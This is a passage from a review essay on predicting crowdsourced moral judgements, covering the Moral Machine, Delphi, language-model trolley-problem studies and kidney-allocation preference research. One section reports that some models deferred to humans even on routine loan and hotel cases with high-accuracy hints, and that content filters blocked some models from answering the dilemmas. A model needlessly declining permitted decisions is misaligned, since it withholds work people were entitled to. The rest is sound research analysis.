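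These respondents also had less data than their response counts suggest. The paper included people with 100 to 500 responses but reports an average of 69 comparisons each, possibly because the public data file uses two rows for every comparison.

This kind of noise makes people appear to disagree more than they do. Suppose three respondents all have a true weight of +1, but the fitted weights are +3, +1 and −1. The average is still correct, but under the fitted weights a random dictator would choose against the feature a third of the time, and the apparent loss would be 67%. The true loss is zero, because all three respondents want the same thing. Some of the 41.8% is probably due to this noise.

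The paper also calculates how much including one respondent's data changes the outcome for another. It randomly splits each respondent's answers into two halves and estimates these effects from each half. The two sets of estimates correlate at only 0.08 for the Moral Machine, compared with 0.90 for kidney allocation, where people answered hundreds of questions. The Moral Machine data therefore cannot show which individuals gain or lose from one another's participation.

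Country models suggest near-unanimity on some policies, while individual models from the same website suggest deep division. Fitting one model per country removes real differences between people along with the noise, while fitting one per person keeps both. A hierarchical model, which neither of the 2026 papers fits, could estimate how much of the variation is real. That would show whether the choice between averaging, voting and drawing lots makes much difference for these dilemmas.

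## Language models as predictors of crowdsourced moral judgements

The models described so far receive each dilemma as a list of features chosen by a researcher. A language model takes the dilemma as text, so it can respond to situations that nobody has coded as features, such as cutting in line to ask for a new spoon.

Some researchers train a language model on crowdsourced judgements to predict what the crowd would say. Others put dilemmas to a general-purpose model and compare its answers with human data. The wording of the question matters in these comparisons, because a model asked which outcome is better gives its own answer, which need not be a prediction of anyone's choice. If researchers instead ask which outcome a particular person chose, they can score the answer like any other prediction. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical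 competence of language models, and found that most of this work checks whether models match human judgements on carefully selected scenarios.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The best-known model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements is Delphi, which researchers in Seattle put online in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the final account of it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi deals with everyday conduct. For "killing a bear" it outputs "it's wrong", and for "killing a bear to save a child" it outputs "it's okay".

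Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgements from four older datasets. Social Chemistry supplies 1.5 million of them, Moral Stories 144,000, Social Bias Frames 28,000 and ETHICS 21,000. Many of the situations come from Reddit, and the judgements come from paid crowdworkers, who were mostly white and American.

The number of separate human judgements is well below 1.7 million, because the team made several items from a single judgement. Social Chemistry contains rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". A program reversed the judgement to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", a statement that Delphi should reject. The team also turned actions into questions, added background to them and varied the grammar. If versions of the same judgement appear in both the training and test data, a model can do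 well on the test by recognising rules it has already seen.

Delphi started as UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model trained further on commonsense questions. Each item in the Norm Bank pairs a text with a target answer. For a situation, the target is a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement, it is "agree" or "disagree", again with a phrase. Training minimises cross-entropy, as it does for the neural networks fitted to Moral Machine answers. Delphi's parameters are just as hard to interpret as those of these networks, so its value depends on its predictions.

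### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. The detailed results in an earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), show that this figure instead measures how often a majority of three new crowdworkers judged Delphi's phrase a plausible answer. On a sample of held-out items, majorities approved 91.2% of the phrases for situations and 94.3% of those for statements, which average to 92.8%. The table lists this figure beside the scores for matching the original labels. The team also tested GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, with and without examples from the Norm Bank in its prompt.

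| Model | Good, discretionary or bad | Bad or not bad | Agree or disagree | Plausible to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Delphi built on a smaller T5 | 80.0% | 91.5% | 97.4% | – |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% | – |
| Most common label | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% | – |

Delphi scores far above the majority baseline on every measure. Its lead over GPT-3 depends on whether answers are scored against the original labels or by raters. With 30 examples, GPT-3 matched the original "bad or not bad" label for 68.9% of situations, but raters accepted 83.9% of its phrases for situations. Much of GPT-3's deficit therefore seems to come from a mismatch with where the Norm Bank's annotators separate "bad" from "not bad", which 30 examples can hardly teach. The effect of training size also supports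 this explanation. A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 items, reached 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for the full set.

The final paper adds GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which score 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict human moral judgement. But examples had helped GPT-3 a great deal, so a fairer test would have given them to GPT-4 too. All of these models are now old. The comparison also lacks an empirical estimate of the best possible score. Annotators disagree about where "good" ends and "discretionary" begins, so 80.4% on the three labels may be close to that limit or well short of it.

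### Do the labels record moral judgements?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that such a model would be unsafe however accurate it was, because the task itself is misconceived.

Part of their argument is that some of the texts are incomplete or ambiguous. A phrase like "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and how much, any of which could change the verdict. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger may be the weapon or may belong to the victim.

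They also object that the Norm Bank merges different kinds of judgement. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", but the drinker has done nothing unethical. Its output is "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant, which is a matter of health, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a matter of religious rules. The word "should" makes this worse because it is ambiguous. Whether someone should do their homework can be a question about their desires, their goals or the rules, and only a question about the rules could be an ethical one.

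Talat and colleagues add that even a perfect fit could only reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. Averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight, but moral opinion has no such check, and majorities have often held views that later generations found abhorrent. Talat and colleagues also argue that a system that issues verdicts sets norms whatever its makers intend, and that the people affected cannot argue with it.

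Jiang and colleagues answer some of this in their 2025 paper. They cite moral psychologists who find no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions, and say that they included both on purpose. That defends the items about etiquette, such as what to wear to a funeral, but not the soy milk item, where no moral norm or convention is broken. They answer the charge that morality varies too much for a machine to learn by saying that law, anthropology and psychology all point to widely shared norms. This doesn't address the objection about contesting verdicts, since people can want to challenge a norm that most others share.

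Delphi's handling of missing context was tested on 259 situations written with varying amounts of added detail. It judged 88.7% of them correctly, against 75.4% for the better version of GPT-3. When a detail changed people's judgements, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, although it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time. The added context was text, so the test did not measure how people judge events they witness.

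Another of the team's tests supports the complaint about merged labels. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a social group, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every rejection as a bias. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, apparently because Delphi had treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is. Bias is still part of the explanation, because some groups, such as homeless people, had higher error rates even with the new wording. Further training on about 78,000 user queries, with labels checked by crowdworkers, reduced the error rate on the original statements to 0.7%.

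Jiang and colleagues now describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of American participants, and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Most of the critique does not undermine this narrower claim. A model can accurately predict what crowdworkers will call "bad" even if they apply the word to allergies, manners and murder, but its accuracy is then weak evidence that it has captured their moral preferences.

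### From a model's answers to a distance

Most comparisons with the Moral Machine involve no training. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto turned the website's dilemmas into text and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Later studies have reused the procedure:

1. A program generates random dilemmas, often 10,000 or more, and describes each as two cases that state who dies and who survives.
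2. The model chooses "Case 1" or "Case 2".
3. The researchers calculate nine average effects from these choices, such as how much more often the model spares the young than the old.
4. They compare the nine effects with those of human respondents.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, make the comparison with a straight-line distance, where h stands for the human effects and m for the model's:

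L₂ = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₉ − m₉)²]

A distance of zero means that all nine effects match the human ones. The human effect for age is 0.49. A model that always spares the younger group has an age effect of 1, so its distance would be 0.51 if its other eight effects matched exactly.

Takemoto found that the models' preferences mostly ran in the same direction as humans', such as sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but were often more uncompromising. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 deviated most. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the test to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to humans, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in over 100 languages and found that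 agreement with human preferences depended on the language of the prompt.

Kwon and colleagues tested 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters came closest to humans, at 0.69 and 0.70. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was furthest from humans, at 1.92.

A model that answered at random provides a baseline for these distances. All nine of its effects would be zero, so its distance from humans would be the distance of the human effects from zero, which is roughly 1.1. Of the 32 models, 22 were further from humans than that. Most of the 22 have fewer than ten billion parameters, and some may have misread the question. One Qwen model with 8 billion parameters tended to save the smaller group, which would happen if it picked the case whose victims should be saved.

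### Why average effects can mislead

An average effect combines answers to thousands of dilemmas, so very different patterns of answers can produce the same value. Suppose 74.5% of people spare the younger group in every age dilemma, which gives the human effect of 0.49. The table compares four imaginary models on these dilemmas.

| Model | Age effect | Gap from human effect | Individual answers predicted |
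|---|---|---|---|
| Always spares the younger group | 1.00 | 0.51 | 74.5% |
| Spares the younger group in an arbitrary 74.5% of dilemmas, the older in the rest | 0.49 | 0.00 | 62.0% |
| Tosses a coin in half the dilemmas, spares the younger group in the rest | 0.50 | 0.01 | 62.3% |
| Always tosses a coin | 0.00 | 0.49 | 50.0% |

The model in the second row matches the human average perfectly, but it treats every dilemma as completely one-sided, when a quarter of people would disagree with the majority. In a quarter of the dilemmas, it also gives the minority's answer. The model in the top row looks badly misaligned on the distance measure, but it predicts individual answers as well as any model could without information about the respondent.

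The "uncompromising" models in Takemoto's study resemble the top row. They get the direction of people's preferences right, but they always give the same answer to a given dilemma. This does not make them worse at predicting a single respondent's answer, but it means they cannot be used to estimate how divided people are.

A better test would compare the model's probability for each outcome with the share of people who chose it, using dilemmas that many people have answered. The dilemmas about age would suit this, since each has hundreds of answers. Kwon and colleagues extracted probabilities from their models by starting the answer with the word "Case" and reading off how likely the model was to continue with "1" or "2", but they used these probabilities to study the models' confidence. Confidence varied much more between models than between moral attributes. People clearly prefer saving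 more lives but are close to evenly split on whether the car should stay on course, whereas most of the models were about equally confident on both.

### Adding randomness to the answers

Kwon and colleagues then asked whether less confident models would agree better with people. They used dropout, which randomly deletes some of a network's connections. Engineers normally apply it only in training, but the team deleted 5% or 10% of the attention weights while the models were answering.

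At 10%, the distance from human effects fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. The best model improved from 0.69 to 0.52, and a small Qwen model improved the most, from 1.81 to 1.30. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human preferences.

Their own measurements make this explanation doubtful. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when a model gives both cases a probability of one half and 0 when it is certain, and they split it into parts:

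total entropy = entropy of the average probability over all dilemmas

conditional entropy = average of the entropies for each dilemma

mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

A model that gives "Case 1" a probability of 1 in half the dilemmas and 0 in the other half has a total entropy of 1 and a conditional entropy of 0. If it gives both cases equal probability in every dilemma, both entropies are 1. Conditional entropy, which measures average uncertainty within each dilemma, hardly changed with dropout, while total entropy and mutual information rose. The models were therefore about as confident about each dilemma, on average, as before. Total entropy rises when the average probability of "Case 1" moves closer to one half, so dropout seems to have weakened a tendency to favour one case number over the other.

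Kwon and colleagues interpreted the rise in mutual information as a sign that the models' answers depended more on the dilemma, and they found that models with a larger rise tended to improve more. But if each dilemma was paired with only one random pattern of deletions, differences caused by those patterns would also count as mutual information, even though they are unrelated to the characters at risk.

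Randomness can also reduce the distance without any gain in understanding. In the table above, replacing half of the top model's answers with coin tosses closes nearly all of its gap from the human effect, even though its accuracy falls from 74.5% to 62.3%. Any model whose effects are too large, or have the wrong sign, moves closer to humans when its effects shrink towards zero. Randomness can't fully explain the results, since the Qwen model that had favoured saving fewer people switched to favouring more. On age and species, agreement sometimes got worse.

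A small check with human raters is inconclusive. Three people answered 100 dilemmas, and the team compared their average answers with the answers of the model that had improved most. The model's mean squared error fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout, but predicting one half for every dilemma would have given an error of 0.25 or less.

### Differences between countries

Extreme answers also hide differences between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on 57,600 decisions about whom a robot should help first. The prompts were in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The paper examined whether the models' choices ranked the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine data.

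For choices between many people and few, the models often could not reproduce the order of human preferences across languages, because they picked the larger group almost every time in every language. Japanese respondents also prefer the larger group, but less strongly than Americans do, and a model that always gives the same answer cannot show this difference in proportions. Calibration was nearly twice as strong for the Western languages as for Chinese and Japanese. Prompts with contrasting cultural examples gave the most consistent improvement, while prompts that only asked the model to reason sometimes made the order worse.

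The audit replaces deaths with lesser harms, such as a missed therapy session or a failed course. It compares only the order of countries, and assumes that this order carries over from car crashes to robots even if the strength of the preferences doesn't. Nobody has collected human answers to the robot dilemmas in the four countries, so a model could fail this test by matching what people there would want from a robot.

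### Predicting what a respondent chose

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) comes closest to scoring general models as predictors. The paper is mainly about when an AI system should act on its own judgement and when it should hand a decision to a person. One of its datasets consists of Moral Machine answers from the United States. The model reads a dilemma and predicts which group the respondent saved. The prompt also gives the respondent's age, sex and education, but attributes them to "the person behind the wheel", although the respondent was a visitor to a website.

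In some runs, the prompt included a hint about how often people made a certain choice under one condition. The hint came from a decision tree trained on the same data.

| Model | Accuracy with hint | Accuracy without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.1% | 39.5% |
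| Mistral Small 24B | 70.2% | 68.4% |

Most of the scores lie between 60% and 71%, compared with about 76% for a pooled logit model with a few dozen weights or fewer. This comparison is rough because the dilemmas differ, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not fit a logit model to their own sample. Mixtral's 39.5% is below chance, so reversing its answers would have given 60.5%. It may have confused the two groups, since the prompt describes who dies but the question is whom to save. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are missing because content filters blocked the dilemmas, and the study includes none of the strongest models of late 2026.

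After each prediction, the model either acted on it or passed the case to a human. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a wrong action and 1 for passing a case to a human. A model that is right 70% of the time would then lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average by acting, so it should pass the case on. In general, the model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for passing a case on to the penalty for an error, which is 75% here.

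The models deferred on between 68% and 100% of the moral dilemmas. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as recognition that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. But some of it is a general tendency to defer, because Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also tended to defer on cases about loans and hotel bookings, even when the hint indicated high accuracy. On the dilemmas, the hint made little difference to how often most models deferred. Whatever the reason for deferring, it was usually the better choice at a cost ratio of four, because the models' accuracies were 71% or less.

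The study also fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on when to defer rather than on respondents' choices. No study published in 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a language model on individual answers to moral dilemmas and compared it with a plain logit model on the same held-out answers. Binz and colleagues used the same kind of fine-tuning to train Centaur on data from psychology experiments. With the Moral Machine, a fine-tuned model given only the dilemma would have the same ceiling of about 80% as any other pooled model, and small networks already come within a few points of it. A language model would have more room to improve if it also received the respondent's earlier answers as text, but a fair comparison would then require a hierarchical logit model given the same answers.

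## Experiments, repeated questions and interviews that test the models

Held-out answers from the Moral Machine come from the same website as the training answers, so any effect the website has on people's answers appears in both. If visitors save women only because they have to pick someone, a model will learn this as a preference for women and score higher on the held-out answers as a result.

To find out whether a model describes moral preferences, researchers have to change how they collect the answers. Some have tested a model's findings on new people, offered options that the website lacked, or asked the same person the same question again. Others have interviewed people about how they decide. Much of the recent work replaces self-driving cars with kidney allocation, in which participants choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

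### Three preregistered experiments

Agrawal and colleagues used scientific regret minimisation to find three patterns in the Moral Machine data. Patterns found by searching millions of answers may be accidents of that dataset, so the team preregistered their predictions and tested all three on new participants. They paid 2,086 people on Mechanical Turk $0.50 each to judge 28 dilemmas built with the Moral Machine's design tool. Fourteen tested the predictions and nine added variety. The other five offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone, and the team excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once.

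In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a human and saving a dog. The human was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an adult man, and the dilemmas also varied the crossing signal and who was in the car's path. Participants saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than the other three, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

The gap is therefore not limited to the website's volunteers. But the experiment is weaker evidence for the separate term that Agrawal and colleagues had added to their model for criminals facing animals, because a plain additive model with a low weight for criminals also predicts that people will save them less often than other men. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would also have needed dilemmas between criminals and other humans. If the low weight alone explains the gap, the weight estimated from those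 dilemmas should also predict how often people save criminals over dogs.

The second experiment tests for an effect that an additive model rules out. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. The two adults cancel out in an additive model, so adding them should make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that it would when the child's side was crossing illegally, because an adult should have known better. The difference was significant in three of the four comparisons with an illegal crossing and in one of the eight others.

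This result supports the prediction. With eight tests at the 5% level, at least one false positive will occur about a third of the time even if no real differences exist. The seven null results are less informative, since a test with 489 answers per dilemma would miss a true difference of five percentage points about two times in three when the shares are near 50%. The team explains the pattern by the legal idea that children lack the knowledge of wrongdoing that guilt requires. Participants did not say what they thought the child knew, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

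In the third experiment, participants chose between saving a man or a woman, or between a large person and an athlete. When the car was heading for the woman or the athlete and there was no crossing signal, the share of participants who saved them was about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossings. When the car was heading for the man or the large person, the share was significantly below halfway. All eight predictions held, four that there would be a difference and four that there would be none.

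Part of that shortfall could come from the logistic curve, which flattens towards zero. If 61% of people save a man who is crossing legally and 17% save one who is crossing illegally, the halfway point is 39%, but an additive logit model predicts 36% when there is no signal. The observed shares were close to those for illegal crossings, which is too low for the curve to explain. Agrawal and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning, in which people who would rather save the woman take the missing signal as a reason to assume the man is at fault.

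The participants in these experiments were new, but they saw the same pictures and had the same two options as visitors to the website.

### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with each question covering one attribute. About half had to choose which of two groups, such as men or women, the car should kill to save the other. The rest had a third option, which was to "treat the lives" of both groups equally.

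When given two options, 87.7% of participants chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. Equal treatment was the most common answer for all eight attributes except the number of lives.

People were assigned to the two versions at random, so the two groups can be compared directly. When equal treatment was an option, at most 2.1% of people wanted the car to favour women. So at least 85% would save women if forced to choose, but would rather the car ignored gender. The weight on "female" in a fitted model describes only what these people do when they have to choose, so it can predict their answers on the website very well and still be a bad instruction for a car.

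A similar calculation applies to age, where about 74.5% of Moral Machine answers spared the younger group. The same figure would result if 49% of respondents always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, sparing the younger group half the time. The data are therefore compatible with a narrow majority wanting cars to ignore age.

The third option may have been more attractive because it was the only one whose wording did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Large majorities still chose this for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). For lawfulness, however, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

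In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers personal features. But this study has the same weakness as the Moral Machine, because the second car considered age, gender and status together. Someone who wanted a car to consider age but not gender had no suitable option.

### The reply and the sliders

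In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately, and fewer people would choose it. The less flattering wording in the second study had already reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

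They also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen on other grounds, and that the age effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. But it would have disappeared only if nearly all visitors had ignored age. If half had, the effect would have been halved.

Their best evidence comes from a part of the website that they had not previously published. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine attributes, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Of those who saw the page, 585,531 people, or more than 99%, moved at least one slider. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness. Social status was the only attribute for which the slider and dilemma results clearly differed.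 Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which may have kept the final positions close to those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern in the sliders that people had moved, but the starting positions could still have influenced where people moved them. Both teams found that equal treatment was the most common explicit answer on gender, fitness and status, and their results differ mainly on age.

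### What an impartial car would do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which means only that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. A car told to treat people equally still needs a rule for choosing where to steer, such as staying on course or picking at random.

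These rules can have very different results. In one of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and swerving could save either one, but not both. Staying on course would be impartial but would kill both. A better impartial rule would be to save as many lives as possible and choose at random which way to swerve.

The team asked 102 people about three dilemmas, each with three versions of the impartial option. The table shows how often they chose it.

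| | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |
| *Impartial option was to stay on course* | 76.1% |
| *Impartial option was to choose at random* | 67.0% |
| *Impartial option was to alternate* | 61.1% |

Two earlier studies, by De Freitas and Cikara and by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (both 2021), found that people preferred random choice to deliberately favouring one group. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people in those studies liked random choice because it was impartial, not for its own sake. The higher support for staying on course fits this explanation, but some participants may have objected to a car that swerves into someone, whatever they thought about impartiality.

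Most of these participants wanted to save the child even when they had an impartial alternative. In the two studies by Bigman and Gray, 77.3% and 61.1% chose equal treatment for age. The samples differ, and this one is small, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Readers have to imagine what a car that treats people "equally" will do, whereas "alternate between killing the child and killing the elderly person" is explicit. The Moral Machine data give a very precise estimate of the average weight on age, but whether most people want a car to use that weight seems to depend on how the question is worded.

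### Asking the same question twice

Asking people the same question repeatedly can distinguish inconsistency within a person from disagreement between people. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* describes an early study of this kind by Boerstler and colleagues (2024), who gave people 60 kidney comparisons a day for ten days and repeated six of them every day. On some of the repeated comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. The samples were small, with 15 people in one study and 40 in another.

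Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting.

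Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The program shuffled the patients and the features each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

When a comparison was repeated, on average 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from the answer they gave more often, with the lowest rates on the easiest comparisons. People were also less consistent when a logit model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar values. That supports the random utility model's account of noise, in which a small disturbance can reverse a close decision. Inconsistency was higher among people who seemed to use more features, and slightly higher among those who took longer to answer.

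### Noise or a change of mind

Some of the inconsistency could come from people changing their views. To check for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each session and measured how often the models agreed. Each model depends on only 60 answers, so noise alone makes them disagree. But noise should affect neighbouring sessions as much as distant ones, whereas a real change in views should make agreement fall as the time between sessions increases.

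Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Some of this fall may be because people who left longer gaps were less careful to begin with, rather than because their judgements changed.

The team then split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. The measures were closely related, with 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. As published, the second measure adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so people who completed fewer sessions would appear less stable unless the team corrected for this.

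Participants with consistent answers came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and looking for an easier way to answer, or may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system meant to follow their preferences should probably ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but it couldn't distinguish the two cases from a record of choices alone.

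### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Suppose a person chooses patient A with probability p, of at least one half, every time they see a certain comparison. A model that always predicts A will be right with probability p, and no model can do better. If the person answers twice, independently, the chance of the same answer both times is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the limit on accuracy in terms of how often people repeat themselves:

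p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If someone repeats their answer 82% of the time, a model can predict at most 90% of their answers. The limit is lower for a model fitted to many people's pooled answers, because people also disagree with one another.

In the kidney study, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, which puts the limit on predictive accuracy at roughly 80% to 94% for the repeated comparisons. The true limits are probably a little lower, because with few repetitions an answer can become the more common one by luck. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would appear 66% consistent on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of the answers.

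More recent data can help a model when people change their minds, but not when their answers vary at random. Two people might see a comparison twice in each of five sessions and choose A eight times and B twice. If the first person's B answers occur at random, no model can be expected to predict more than 80% of their answers. If the second person chose A throughout the first four sessions and B in the fifth, a model trained on the early sessions will get both of the last answers wrong, but one trained on newer answers could get them right.

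Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each participant. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. A version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all groups.

For the most unstable people, networks trained on a single session also tended to get worse over time, but only by a few points. Most of the difference between stable and unstable people existed from the start, which suggests that noise is the bigger problem. But the comparison is partly circular. If a simple model describes someone's answers badly, their session models are likely to differ and their error rate is likely to be high, even if that person follows a perfectly stable but complicated rule.

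### Choosing the most informative question

Noise and changes of mind can also undermine active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests this on simulated respondents, most of whom add up weighted features. It compares random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair of options for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the pair expected to provide the most information. Each respondent answered up to 50 questions.

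In one set of simulations, respondents changed their weights partway through. Some dropped all but their most important feature, some began to use more features, and some switched to new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning, in some cases within ten questions of an early change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had been chosen to refine weights that the respondent no longer held, and the old answers still influenced which questions came next.

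Active learning could also lose its advantage when the model had the wrong form. The simulation fitted a weighted sum to respondents who used a small decision tree, combined features, or considered something missing from the model. The active methods still helped when the mismatch was small, but they did only about as well as random questions when it was large, because a question that is informative about a weighted sum may reveal little about a tree.

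The effect of noise depended on where the simulation introduced it. When noise was added to the difference in value, the Bayesian method stayed ahead even when there was a lot of it. When the respondent's weights were redrawn before every question, active learning helped only if the variation was small. This difference may be partly due to the amount of noise rather than its source. Features ran from 1 to 10, so redrawing the weights disturbs a typical random comparison about four times as much as adding noise with the same nominal standard deviation.

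The simulations suggest some remedies, such as giving early answers less weight or allowing for combinations of features. But each remedy addresses a particular problem, and a researcher may not know which problem affects a respondent's answers. A trial that randomly assigned real people to actively chosen or random questions would show which problems matter in practice.

### How people say they decide

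For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Participants discussed which features should count, then chose between patients in three comparisons and explained their reasons. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone. They came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers to them.

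Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants used those numbers to decide when a patient's waiting time became important. In a model fitted to their answers, the effect of this information would have looked like a moral preference.

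In hard cases, eight participants eventually based their decision on a single feature, much as a lexicographic rule would, although several had first set aside features on which the patients hardly differed. Four gave each patient points, sometimes more for important features. Others adjusted their priorities to the case. One usually favoured people who had waited longest but would make an exception for a patient with only a year to live. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

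A plain weighted sum cannot represent most of these rules. Yet when participants rated five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose "assign weights and add them up" as the closest to their own. They could say which features had more weight but not how much more. Some also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

The interviews may have changed the views they were meant to record. Four participants revised an opinion while explaining it, including two who changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their choice. People may also describe a tidier process than the one they used. Their explanations are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test against their choices.

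### Models built to follow these accounts

The models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to kidney choices draw on these reported rules. They replace each weight with a curve hᵢ, which gives the value of every level of feature i:

P(A) = σ(h₁(a₁) + … + hₖ(aₖ) − h₁(b₁) − … − hₖ(bₖ))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and σ is the logistic function. If h is a straight line for every feature, the model is the ordinary logit model. A curve that jumps between zero and one dependent and then stays flat represents the rule that it matters whether a patient has dependents, but not how many. In the tests on real people, one feature could also change the curves for the others.

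The table compares the average accuracy of models fitted to each person separately. The two studies are by Boerstler and colleagues. The simulated choices come from five artificial decision-makers programmed with rules from the interviews. The curve model's scores are from the version that uses the logistic formula.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
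| Learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | – |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

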